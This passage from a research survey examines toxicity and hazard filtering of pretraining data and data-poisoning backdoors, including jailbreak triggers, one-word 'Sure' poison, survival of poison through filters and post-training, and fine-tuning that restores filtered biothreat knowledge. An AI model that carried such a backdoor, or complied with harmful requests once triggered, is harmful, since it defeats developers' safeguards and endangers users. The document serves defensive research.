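They attribute the lower toxic totals of C4 and FineWeb to keyword filters. The table supports this for sexual content but not for hate, whose share is, if anything, slightly higher in the two cleaned corpora than in the raw crawl. This must be partly because quality filters removed shopping pages, which raised the share of news and discussion of every sort. The differences are also small relative to the prompt's error rates. Still, the first row of the table is evidence against assuming that a cleaned corpus is largely free of hateful pages.

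Hate is hard to filter because pages that discuss hate or violence outnumber pages that promote them by more than ten to one in FineWeb (second row). A filter with HarmFormer's recall of 0.44 that wrongly deleted 5% of the topical pages would remove 0.13% of the corpus correctly and 0.18% by mistake. The mistakes would fall on history, journalism and writing against racism. Mendu and colleagues found that most of HarmFormer's false positives were topical pages, chiefly ones that report a hateful incident or statement without endorsing it.

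Much of the harm from filtering falls on the people whom hate speech targets. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge and colleagues found that C4's word list disproportionately removed text from and about minorities. Some terms on such lists are reclaimed slurs or ordinary words for sexual identity. Classifiers can learn a similar bias from their training labels. If annotators mark comments in a dialect as rude more often than other comments, the classifier learns to treat features of the dialect as signs of abuse. Soldaini and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), by Xu and colleagues, as evidence that existing methods discriminate against minority groups.

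They checked their own classifier for this. They collected Reddit comments from location-based forums with more than 50,000 comments each, and treated each forum as a rough sample of a local variety of English. At every threshold, the share of comments flagged as toxic differed by less than 5% between any two places, which they interpreted as little to no bias. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the check compares places, and people in the same American cities use several varieties of English, including African American Vernacular English. If the 5% means percentage points, it is also nearly as large as the total share of web text the filter removes at the chosen setting.

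Over-filtering a dialect might help the attack that Abbas and colleagues studied. A filter that deletes harmless writing in a dialect leaves less clean text to dilute any poison that gets through. This is a conjecture, because Abbas and colleagues varied the amount of poison but not the amount of ordinary dialect text around it.

### Whether a model needs some toxic text

Longpre and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained on toxicity-filtered text were worse at recognising toxic language and at answering questions in most subject areas. Soldaini and colleagues found that stricter filtering improved results on general benchmarks. The two results may not conflict, because a classifier trained on internet comments, with its threshold at almost zero, probably deletes a lot of quarrelsome and careless writing along with the abuse, and so works partly as a quality filter. The test runs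 by Soldaini and colleagues do not show whether the models could still recognise abuse.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* whether pretraining on toxic text makes a model easier to detoxify later. Developers mostly release models after post-training, so a pretrained model's toxicity may matter less than how easily post-training can remove it.

Their argument starts from the way a network stores concepts. It represents many features as directions in its internal activation space, and because there are more features than dimensions, the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of feature *i* as

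E(*i*) = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |v(*i*) · v(*j*)|,

where each v is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means that the feature has a direction to itself, and a value of 1 that it shares its direction with another. If toxicity is heavily entangled, pushing the model away from it also disturbs unrelated abilities. In a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, one group of features was rare in the training data and highly entangled. As the team added more data for that group, its entanglement fell towards the average of the rest. Filtered corpora make toxicity a rare feature in this sense.

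They then trained OLMo-1B models on a fixed amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, until it made up between 0% and 25% of the mixture. They trained two models on each mixture. The models with more 4chan text recognised toxic statements better, and a moderate amount slightly raised scores on a general knowledge test. A simple classifier using the models' internal activations also separated toxic from harmless text more accurately, but only by about one percentage point on average.

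To detoxify the models, the team mainly used steering, which shifts the activations of selected components away from the toxic direction while the model generates text. The table shows toxicity scores out of 100 on two standard sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The last column shows the loss on ordinary text, and a higher loss means more damage to general ability.

| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
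|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan text is clearly more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering, it is much less toxic on both ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, with almost no increase in loss. The advantage is less consistent with stronger steering. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the C4 model raise loss by about the same amount, but the 4chan model is less toxic only on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), not on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The benefit of steering shrinks when 4chan text exceeds 10% of the training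 data.

Ordinary post-training gave a similar pattern. After direct preference optimisation, the ToxiGen score was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the model trained with 10% 4chan text, but after supervised fine-tuning the gap was under two points. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically optimised prompts. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model, a difference of 15 prompts that could be due to chance.

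Li and colleagues overstate their result when they call it a definitive answer to whether toxic data should be filtered. Their models were small and were trained on little text. Their "clean" corpus also contained toxic text, since Mendu and colleagues count about 2% of C4's pages as toxic. Developers who release the raw pretrained model, or whose users can undo the post-training, get the harm of toxic data without the remedy. Li and colleagues themselves say that practitioners should determine the right amount of toxic data by experiment, and that 25% is far too much.

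The DPO result may be the study's most useful finding about poisoning. Roughly two billion tokens of abusive text, a tenth of the model's training data, raised its ToxiGen score by eight points, but standard post-training with DPO then lowered the score below that of the clean model. Flooding the web with hateful text therefore seems unlikely to make a model's answers more hateful across the board. The result does not cover backdoors. Without the trigger, a model with a planted hateful behaviour gives its usual polite answers, so post-training has no abusive answers to correct.

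### Which developers filter, and which sources they exempt

Large developers have always differed in how they handle toxic pretraining text. Soldaini and colleagues reviewed what companies had disclosed by early 2024. OpenAI reported using word lists and classifiers to remove documents that violated its usage policies, particularly erotic content, from GPT-4's pretraining data. Google used Perspective API to identify toxic text for PaLM 2 and attached control tokens to steer the model, but did not say whether it deleted any text. Meta appears not to have filtered Llama 2's data for toxicity and to have dealt with toxic output later in training, roughly as Li and colleagues recommend. Anthropic had disclosed almost nothing about Claude's data.

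The reports from 2025 and 2026 are just as mixed. Apertus, JT-Safe and JoyAI-LLM Flash were all trained on text filtered for toxic or prohibited content. The Apertus filter uses a fixed quota instead of a threshold, so it removes 5% of a language's pages however many are toxic. Mendu and colleagues estimate a smaller toxic share than that in each of their three corpora, though their estimates cover only English.

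Soldaini and colleagues wrote in 2024 that future versions of Dolma, the OLMo project's corpus, would start from more of the crawl and use stricter thresholds. The web stages of *Olmo 3* instead have no toxicity classifier, so hateful text on an ordinary website is less likely to be filtered out than it was in Dolma, unless the quality classifier ranks it low.

Even in Dolma, the filter covered only some of the sources. Its datasheet lists the steps for each one:

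- Web pages from Common Crawl and C4 went through both classifiers.
- Reddit posts did too, and the team also dropped 26,123 forums that were banned or marked as adult, and comments with fewer than three votes.
- Code from GitHub went through filters for quality, personal data and passwords, but not for toxicity.
- Scientific papers and public-domain books had no toxicity filter.
- For Wikipedia and Wikibooks, the only filter was a minimum length of about 25 words.

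Zhang and colleagues were right that Dolma's developers did not filter Wikipedia for toxicity. Wikipedia and the other exempt sources supply 491 billion of Dolma's 3,059 billion tokens, or 16%, and most of that is code. Exempting Wikipedia is reasonable if the worry is ordinary abuse, because its editors delete abuse and a classifier would flag many articles on slurs and massacres. The exemption makes less sense if the worry is an attacker who times an edit to land just before the archive is copied.

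Zhang and colleagues probably overestimated the amount of text at stake, however. They put Wikipedia at 4.3% of the OLMo training data, but Dolma's table gives 4.3 billion tokens for Wikipedia and Wikibooks together, which is 0.14% of the corpus. Unless the OLMo mix repeated Wikipedia about thirty times, they seem to have misread the unit. The Wikipedia edits in their estimate would then make up about 0.009% of the corpus instead of 0.27%. That is still 280 million tokens, and nine times the rate at which their gibberish backdoor survived post-training. For hateful text without a trigger, it is very little, about a thousandth of the share that Li and colleagues added to raise their model's ToxiGen score by eight points.

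## Answers to harmful requests

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it has learned to refuse, such as a request for help with a crime. Attackers usually have to search for jailbreaks, often by trying many versions of a prompt on a particular model. With a jailbreak backdoor, anyone who knew the trigger could skip this search and add the trigger to any harmful request, while the model would still refuse harmful requests without it.

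In its simplest form, the poison contains a harmful question, the trigger and an answer that complies. How easily a filter can detect it depends on the question. A hateful speech written on request contains the abuse that toxicity filters are built to detect, but instructions for committing fraud can be polite, and a classifier trained on insulting comments would probably score them as clean. A safety classifier that checks whether a text helps someone do harm is better suited to polite answers. But it would also have to distinguish the poison from crime reporting, novels and the public datasets that developers use to train refusals, which contain many of the same questions.

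### A backdoor that did not survive post-training

Zhang and colleagues took harmful questions from HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations that Anthropic collected to train assistants. They added the trigger to each question and followed it with an unsafe answer. The poison again made up 0.1% of the training tokens. After post-training, they tested the poisoned and clean models on harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, with the trigger attached. They used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, to identify unsafe answers.

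They found no consistent evidence that the poisoned models were less safe than the clean ones. Their other three payloads did not fail this way, and the gibberish payload worked with a hundredth as much poison.

The trigger did change the models' behaviour, however, often making them produce incoherent text. In the team's printed example from the 7-billion-parameter model, the answer to a request for a hateful speech opens by agreeing, gives a heading on the topic and then repeats nearly meaningless phrases. The model had apparently learned to comply but could produce little meaningful content.

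Zhang and colleagues suggest that after a short pretraining run, their models may have been too weak to learn a pattern as complex as a coherent answer to an unsafe request. They think a more capable model might learn it from enough poisoned data. The poisoned examples may also have been poor training data, since the one unsafe answer printed in the paper's appendix is vague and rambling.

The choice of data probably mattered too. The safety part of post-training used safe answers from HH-RLHF, which also supplied the poison's questions, so the models were trained to give safe answers to the same kind of question that the poison had taught them to answer harmfully. Real developers may well do something similar, because they also draw on public collections of harmful questions. Post-training did not counter the gibberish backdoor in this way, because nothing in the post-training data dealt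 with random characters.

### Harmful answers in fine-tuning data

Souly and colleagues tested the same payload at a later stage and got a very different result. They started from two assistants that already refused harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters) and GPT-3.5-Turbo, again through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

To build the data, they had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, expand a published list of harmful questions into 2,000 new ones. They discarded the questions that Llama did not refuse, along with training questions that were too similar to the test questions. Llama supplied the refusals, and a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied the harmful answers. Each fine-tuning set mixed three kinds of example:

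- ordinary instructions with ordinary answers;
- harmful questions without the trigger, followed by refusals;
- harmful questions with the trigger, followed by harmful answers.

There were always as many refusals as poison examples, so a set of 1,000 examples with 100 poison examples would also contain 100 refusals and 800 ordinary examples. A set of 100,000 with the same 100 poison examples would contain 99,800 ordinary examples, and the poison's share would fall from 10% to 0.1%.

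The team fine-tuned each model for one pass through the data, ran each setting five times and had GPT-4o judge whether the answers complied. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poison examples. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made very little difference for Llama, and the pattern was the same for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The Llama models still refused when the trigger was missing or replaced with a similar-looking string. They also did about as well on standard benchmarks as models fine-tuned without poison.

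The number of poison examples is harder to interpret because the experiment added matching refusals along with them, so it does not separate the effects of the two. An attacker who contributes to someone else's dataset cannot count on the developer to include the right number of refusals. If the attacker has to supply those as well, they must contribute twice as many examples in total.

### Why the two stages give different results

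For a harmful request *x*, the strength of a jailbreak backdoor is the gap

G(*x*) = P(comply | *x* with trigger) − P(comply | *x* alone).

Before fine-tuning, a finished assistant almost never answers harmful requests, with or without the trigger. In the fine-tuning experiments, the poisoned examples make it more likely to answer when the trigger is present, while the refusals keep it unlikely to answer when the trigger is absent. The trigger is the only consistent difference between the two kinds of example, so training strongly favors using it.

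A model in the middle of pretraining has not yet learned to refuse, so it is already likely to comply with a harmful request, with or without the trigger. Poisoned examples that show compliance after a trigger therefore teach it little beyond what it would predict from the question alone. If the gap between the probabilities of complying with and without the trigger stays small, post-training will lower both together, and the backdoor will disappear before anyone can use it.

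Souly and colleagues treat the missing refusals only as a measurement problem. The lack of refusals may also be a problem for the attacker, but neither team tested this. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the incoherent answers in the earlier experiment show that the models had learned to associate something with the trigger.

The order of training also differs, because the poison was part of the last training the model received in Souly and colleagues' experiments, whereas two rounds of clean post-training followed it in the pretraining experiment. But later training does not always erase a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors planted by fine-tuning survived later safety training. Zhang and colleagues describe that work as a simulation, because the poisoning took place after pretraining and used large amounts of malicious data. Souly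 and colleagues note that the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors persisted best in larger models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad, a setting they consider potentially more realistic than small models with supervised fine-tuning.

A finished model can also already write a fluent answer to almost any request, so the poison only has to remove the refusal. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the models first had to learn to write such answers.

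For training-data auditors, the fine-tuning result is a strong warning about small instruction datasets from contractors and public repositories, but it is much less informative about web text. The pretraining result is more relevant to web text, but it comes from models of at most 7 billion parameters trained on only 100 billion tokens. It is therefore weak evidence that a much larger model trained on trillions of tokens would be safe.

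### A published poison corpus in public pipelines

Neither experiment involved a filter. The closest test comes from a different group, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Anti-AI in the Wild*, is mostly about online hostility to generative AI and tools for disrupting AI training, but for comparison they also ran three published poison corpora through the filters that developers use on pretraining data.

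One of these corpora was preference data containing a jailbreak backdoor, which Rando and Tramèr had built for *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2024). Zhang, Jiang and colleagues paired 2,000 poisoned documents with their clean originals. The poisoned documents have fluent harmful answers where the originals have short refusals.

They then compared how often the two versions survived. When they applied a set of individual filters in sequence, the poison survived 4.6 percentage points more often than the clean text. Across full pipelines, the difference ranged from 5.9 points in favour of the clean text to 6.4 points in favour of the poison. With 2,000 pairs, these are differences of about 118 and 128 documents.

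Some filters accept poisoned documents more often than clean ones because the refusals in clean documents are short. One widely used set of rules, which checks length, symbols and common words, accepted the poisoned documents 0.5 to 5.3 percentage points more often. A classifier that rates the educational value of web pages gave almost the same average score to the harmful answers (0.93) and the refusals (0.95).

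These figures would be alarming if the pipelines had been looking for harmful content, but for the most part they were not. The paper's appendix lists the stages of each pipeline:

| Pipeline for text | Main stages | Filter for harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Address filter, text extraction, language, quality rules, near-duplicates | No toxicity stage |
| C4 | Language, line-by-line rules, duplicates | List of blocked words |
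| DCLM-baseline | Text extraction, quality rules, duplicates, learned quality classifier | No toxicity stage |

None of the three has a toxicity classifier or a hazardous-content filter. The result therefore shows that quality filters barely distinguish a harmful answer from a refusal, which is expected because they don't assess subject matter. It is not evidence that jailbreak poison would get past a filter designed to find it.

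C4's word list is the only test of a content filter, even a partial one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues report a range across pipelines rather than a figure for each, so it is unclear whether the word list caused the 5.9-point loss. A word list would also tend to treat both members of a pair alike if the offensive word is in their shared question.

The comparison also gives little information about how many poisoned documents survive in total. Two versions can have nearly equal survival rates because a pipeline keeps most of both or because it removes almost everything. In the same study, the DCLM-baseline pipeline kept only 1.2% of a sample of documents from FineWeb, which other filters had already accepted. If it was equally strict with the jailbreak pairs, the two versions' survival rates could hardly have differed by more than a percentage point or two, regardless of what the answers contained.

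The corpus was designed to corrupt training on human preferences and was not written for the web, so even a high survival rate would not show that it could plant a backdoor during pretraining.

### Poison that only agrees

A safety classifier can flag a harmful answer only if the poison contains one. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) tested whether an attack could work without one, using poison in which the assistant's entire answer is the word "Sure".

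Like Souly and colleagues, Tan and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on finished assistants, in this case two instruction-trained Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5-Turbo. From a public set of 5,000 harmful prompts, they selected ones that the model being fine-tuned had refused, added a trigger to each and paired it with the one-word answer. They included an equal number of other harmful prompts without the trigger, each followed by a refusal, and filled the rest of the dataset with ordinary instructions. The Llama datasets contained 1,000 to 10,000 examples, of which 5 to 250 were poisoned.

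For the Llama models, they trained and tested each configuration three times, with 100 harmful prompts that the original model had refused. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was unsafe. It helps to write the attack's success as a product:

P(unsafe answer | trigger) = P(agreement | trigger) × P(harmful continuation | trigger, agreement).

The model learns only the first factor from the poison, which contains no example of the second, so any harmful continuation has to come from what the model learned before.

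With about 50 poison examples, every model agreed close to 100% of the time, but how often the models went on to give harmful content varied a great deal. Llama models did so in 60% to 80% of cases, while GPT-3.5-Turbo replied only with the single word of agreement. As in earlier work, the number of poison examples mattered much more than the size of the dataset.

| Poison questions | Model | Poison examples needed for near-constant agreement | Unsafe answers with trigger | Unsafe answers without trigger |
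|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Llama, 1 billion parameters | about 50 | about 80% | below 15% |
| Harmful | GPT-3.5-Turbo | about 50 | about 0% | about 15% with 1,000 examples, near 0% with 2,500 |
| Harmless | Llama, 1 billion parameters | about 150 | about 20% | about 5% |

For the test in the last row, Tan and colleagues removed all harmful prompts from the fine-tuning data, so the poisoned examples contained no questions or answers that a safety classifier could flag. The models still learned to agree whenever the trigger was present, but only about a fifth of the small Llama's answers to harmful requests were unsafe. GPT-3.5-Turbo again gave almost no unsafe answers.

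The paper's abstract correctly stresses that the training data contained no harmful outputs, but in the main experiment the poisoned questions were still harmful requests. A filter that checks the whole example might well flag it, even though one that checks only the answers would find nothing. Tan and colleagues assume that content filters and toxicity detectors would be unlikely to catch such data. They also describe the poison as less than 1% of the dataset, which is true of 50 examples among 10,000, but 50 among 1,000 is 5%.

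They interpret the word of agreement as a gate inside the model that switches off its caution, and they attribute the GPT-3.5-Turbo result to stronger safety training. The behavioural results alone do not establish either claim. The poisoned answers end after one word, so a model that learned them exactly would stop there too. Whether it does could depend on how the training software marks the end of an answer, which may differ between OpenAI's service and the recipe used for Llama. The GPT-3.5-Turbo result may therefore reflect closer imitation of the poisoned answers rather than greater safety.

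Some of the unsafe answers without the trigger can also be explained without the backdoor. The original model had refused every test prompt once, but a model that answers with some randomness will comply with a few of them on a second attempt. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals further. The difference between the rates of unsafe answers with and without the trigger is therefore a better measure of the backdoor than the success rate alone.

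There are several reasons to doubt that this attack would work in pretraining. It makes a model skip a refusal that it has already learned, and a model in pretraining has learned none. Later post-training would then train the model to refuse, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The refusals that Tan and colleagues matched to the poison would also be missing unless the attacker planted them. A model in pretraining learns to predict the whole of each document, so a one-word answer would be a tiny part of what it learns from the page. Quality rules also remove short fragments like a page with one question and one word, whatever the subject.

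Tan and colleagues recommend that defenders look at the structure of the data as well as its content. Very different questions that all have the same one-word answer are suspicious, especially if they concern dangerous subjects. A word that keeps appearing at the end of unrelated prompts is also suspicious. A developer can easily run these checks on an instruction dataset of 10,000 examples. They are harder to apply to billions of web pages, where short repeated answers and odd endings are common.

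### Weaker forms or new wording

These results could mean that filtering forces an attacker to use weaker versions of the payload, or that it only makes the attacker change the wording, after which the attack works as before.

The best evidence that the payload weakens without harmful answers comes from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which two teams fine-tuned through the same service. Souly and colleagues planted a working backdoor using explicit harmful answers, while Tan and colleagues used agreement alone and got almost no harmful content. The comparison isn't exact, because the teams used different questions, and GPT-4o judged compliance for one team and safety for the other. But the difference is in the direction one would expect if the model learns much of the harmful behavior from the harmful answers.

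In the small Llama model, too, making the poison harder to flag weakened the attack. When the poison had harmful questions but no harmful answers, the trigger raised the rate of unsafe answers by at least 65 percentage points. When the questions were also harmless, the increase was about 15 points and required roughly three times as many poison examples.

A success rate of 60% to 80% is still high. Screening only the answers in a fine-tuning set would have stopped the explicit poison but missed one that worked almost as well on Llama. Even a 20% success rate could be useful to an attacker who can ask repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The true figure would be lower because attempts are not independent, as some requests probably fail every time.

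Tan and colleagues removed the harmful content rather than just rewording it, and relied on the target model to supply it. This makes the attack depend on properties of the model that the attacker does not control, such as what information it can supply and whether it continues after agreeing to a request. The evidence from fine-tuning therefore suggests that filtering pushes this payload into weaker and less reliable forms. That evidence comes mostly from one company's preprint on small or old models, and Tan and colleagues list their narrow range of models as a limitation.

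The evidence cannot settle the question for pretraining, because even the explicit form failed in pretraining. It also gives no number of documents to use in the recall calculation that worked for gibberish, so a developer cannot work out how much jailbreak poison a filter must remove. The evidence shows only that 100 million tokens were not enough in one set of small models.

If the poison teaches a model only to agree to harmful requests, the harmful content in its answers must come from the rest of the training data. A hazardous-content filter that removed detailed instructions for some crime from that data could leave the backdoored model willing to help but unable to say much of use, even if the filter missed the poison. This is an inference from how the attack works, and it could apply only to specialised subjects, because a model can write an insult or a threatening letter without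 training on rare documents.

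## Hazardous scientific knowledge

A backdoor meant to release dangerous technical knowledge, for example about biological weapons, needs both a disposition to answer when the trigger appears and the knowledge itself. As with Tan and colleagues' one-word poison, the chance of success is a product:

P(real help | trigger) = P(attempt to answer | trigger) × P(correct content | attempt).

A planted disposition changes only the first factor, the chance that the model attempts to help. Suppose, hypothetically, that a backdoor raises this chance from 1% to 90%, and that 40% of the model's attempts are correct. The model would then give real help 36% of the time when triggered. If the developer had filtered the subject out of the training text, so that only 2% of attempts were correct, that figure would fall to 1.8%. The trigger would still raise the chance of an attempt to 90%, but the filter would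 have reduced the harm without needing to find any poison documents.

An attacker could plant the knowledge as well as the disposition, but then the poison would contain technical text that a hazardous-content filter, unlike a toxicity filter, is designed to detect. The attacker would also need to have the knowledge already, and could then share it without corrupting a language model. Planting only the disposition is easier to hide, but it relies on other people's pages for the facts.

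### Taking one subject out of a corpus

In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether a developer can remove such facts. Most of the team came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. A version with the same main figures appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

The experiments targeted "biothreat proxy knowledge", which is biology close to weapons work but harmless enough to study in the open, rather than real weapons information. The standard measure is WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that subject experts wrote on topics such as virology and genetic engineering. WMDP-Bio has a companion collection of 24,453 documents on the same topics, published for experiments in removing knowledge from models.

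The first stage of the filter is a blocklist. The team used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract key terms from the 24,453 documents, yielding about 6,000 terms by EleutherAI's count. A program then searched more than 400 million training documents for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them without further checks. This takes very little computing power, and it cleared about 91% of the documents.

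In the second stage, a classifier checks the documents that the blocklist caught. The team fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small text-classification model, on 198,184 examples of proxy documents, ordinary biology and general text. It estimates the probability that a document belongs to the unwanted subject, and the filter removes the document if the estimate exceeds a threshold. A reminder to cover your cough to avoid spreading pathogens might reach this stage because of its vocabulary, but the classifier should let it through. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the language model.

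O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from a web corpus called DCLM. The last 50 billion, the "annealing" stage, contained more high-quality and specialised text.

| Model | Main 500 billion tokens | Final 50 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No filter | No filter |
| Strong filter | Blocklist alone removes 8.42% of documents | Blocklist alone removes 9.36% |
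| Weak filter | Blocklist alone removes 8.42% of documents | Blocklist and classifier together remove 4.96% |

Both filtered models were therefore trained on the same main corpus, and the classifier affected only the last eleventh of the weak-filter model's training text. The team chose simple filters and accepted over-filtering to miss as little hazardous text as possible.

In the final stage, the blocklist flagged 9.36% of all documents and the classifier rejected 4.96%, so almost half of the flagged documents passed the classifier. If the classifier was right, using the blocklist alone would delete nearly one harmless document for every harmful one. The share of harmless documents among those deleted is probably higher in ordinary web text, where serious biology is rarer.

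### Testing what a model does not know

Multiple-choice scores can overstate a model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for random guessing. They used two stricter versions of the test. The first drops questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. The second has 1,076 questions and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer without showing it the options together.

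On the second version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. On the first, they scored below the baseline but above chance. Models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations on a chosen subject, scored lower still. Filtering caused no apparent net loss of ability outside biology.

These models had no instruction training and so had never learned to refuse, which means their scores measure almost only the second factor in the product, what the model knows. The team also tried to draw out the knowledge with two kinds of prompt, one containing 16 worked examples and the other an optimised string of characters. The filtered models resisted the optimised string better on average than the circuit-breaking models did, but resisted the worked examples less well. Like a backdoor trigger, a prompt attack adds no facts about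 the subject, so these results are some evidence that a trigger alone would get little out of a filtered model.

However, the filter matched the test unusually closely. The blocklist came from documents that accompany the benchmark, so the filter searched for the vocabulary of the subject on which the team later tested the models. A developer who wants to remove real hazards would first have to define them and collect examples.

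### Retraining a filtered model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and doing so removes most safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer removed them. They attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 documents in two passes, which came to about 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. They ran the attack four times, twice updating all the weights and twice using LoRA.

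The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the circuit-breaking models. They were the most resistant in every test except the one that altered the models' internal activations directly and used multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

Researchers disagree about how reassuring 10,000 steps should be. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the same result as the amount of training needed to recover the knowledge, and estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues concede that the computation is cheap but expect the data to be the obstacle. They point out that WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on datasets and tests that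 are harmless by design.

Maiwald and colleagues found a similar weakness in protein language models, which learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters and left viral proteins out of the training data. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models and hardly changed performance on other proteins. But fine-tuning on the removed sequences, which were readily available in this case, restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model.

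None of these experiments involved planted poison. The researchers removed naturally occurring text, whose writers had no reason to evade a filter, and then tested attacks by someone who already has the finished model. That person chooses the text the model is given, can concentrate it on one subject, and does the final training. Someone who plants pages on the web controls none of this, and post-training comes after any planted text that passes the filter.

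The tampering results still help to compare the two payloads. The attack used 305 million tokens, which is 0.055% of the models' pretraining text and more than 700 times the text in the 250 documents that taught Souly and colleagues' models to produce gibberish. Restoring a model's knowledge of a field seems to take far more text than teaching it a behavior like producing gibberish. The comparison doesn't hold if an attacker cares about one narrow topic instead of a field, because repeating a few facts might take much less text, though nobody appears to have measured this.

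*Deep Ignorance* includes one attempt to plant text as a defence. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the 24,453 documents with false biology, in one version with changes a non-expert would not notice and another with obvious changes. They mixed these into the final stage of training, hoping to make the models confidently wrong. The false documents slowed relearning slightly, but the team found no compelling evidence that they improved on filtering alone, and training on them often raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that biology-flavoured text made the models better at exploiting the tests, and that documents written one at a time did not produce a coherent false belief.

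### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of scoring a document for harm. The method that took the least compute counted the names of dangerous things, and the one that took the most used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge the document against written rules. For another, the team trained a "canary" model on harmful documents and flagged any text that this model predicted much better than an ordinary model did, as measured by perplexity.

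Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the labelled documents for testing the classifiers, since none were available. The harmless documents answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions. A version of the model without refusal training wrote the harmful ones, which answered WMDP questions. The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifier had the highest F1 score, 0.96, but running it over a whole corpus would have cost too much. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94 and scanned the pretraining data.

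They then trained models in pairs, one on unfiltered and one on filtered data, with the same number of examples in each. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing gives 25%, so the filtered model kept

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

of the advantage over guessing, and Chen and colleagues report this as a 33% reduction. They saw no significant drop in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or harmless natural science.

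The fall of 2.9 percentage points is modest, and the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance. Both scores are below the 46% that always choosing the longest answer gets on the biology part of WMDP, so it is hard to tell how much of either reflects knowledge. The team chose the filter and threshold using the same benchmarks it reports, so the 2.9-point fall may somewhat overstate the method's effect.

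Chen and colleagues' most useful finding for auditors is that adding the Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifier as a second check behind the small one made the filter worse, even though it had the best F1 score. Models trained with this filter did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained without any filter. The researchers suggest that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones on which they had compared the classifiers. An F1 of 0.94 on generated text is therefore weak evidence about recall on the web. The study left open how much of the lost ability fine-tuning or prompting would recover.

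### Useful text removed and hazardous text kept

Much hazardous knowledge is dual-use, meaning that the same text can be used for medicine or defence as well as weapons. A filter that works on whole documents has to keep or drop each one entirely, even when the developer wants to exclude only a small part, such as one paragraph in a long paper on vaccine design or a passing mention of a technique in a history of epidemics.

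Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether filtering individual tokens works better than filtering whole documents. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. The token filter either hid the medical tokens from the model or let the model read them without training it to predict them. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did.

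Rathi and Radford expressed the effect as a slowdown. For the largest model, removing tokens reduced medical ability to the level an unfiltered model would reach with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering documents gave about a thirtyfold slowdown. Both effects grew with model size, which matters because commercial models are far larger than any in these experiments. Even the larger slowdown left the model with some medical knowledge, and they measured it on text prediction. In free-response answers to common medical questions, the token-filtered models were correct about a tenth as often as the baseline.

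A filter that misses a small share of the hazardous text may leave a large model with more knowledge than that share suggests. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. However, they found that a poor classifier can still work if the developer lowers its threshold and accepts more false positives, given enough pretraining computation to make up for the lost text.

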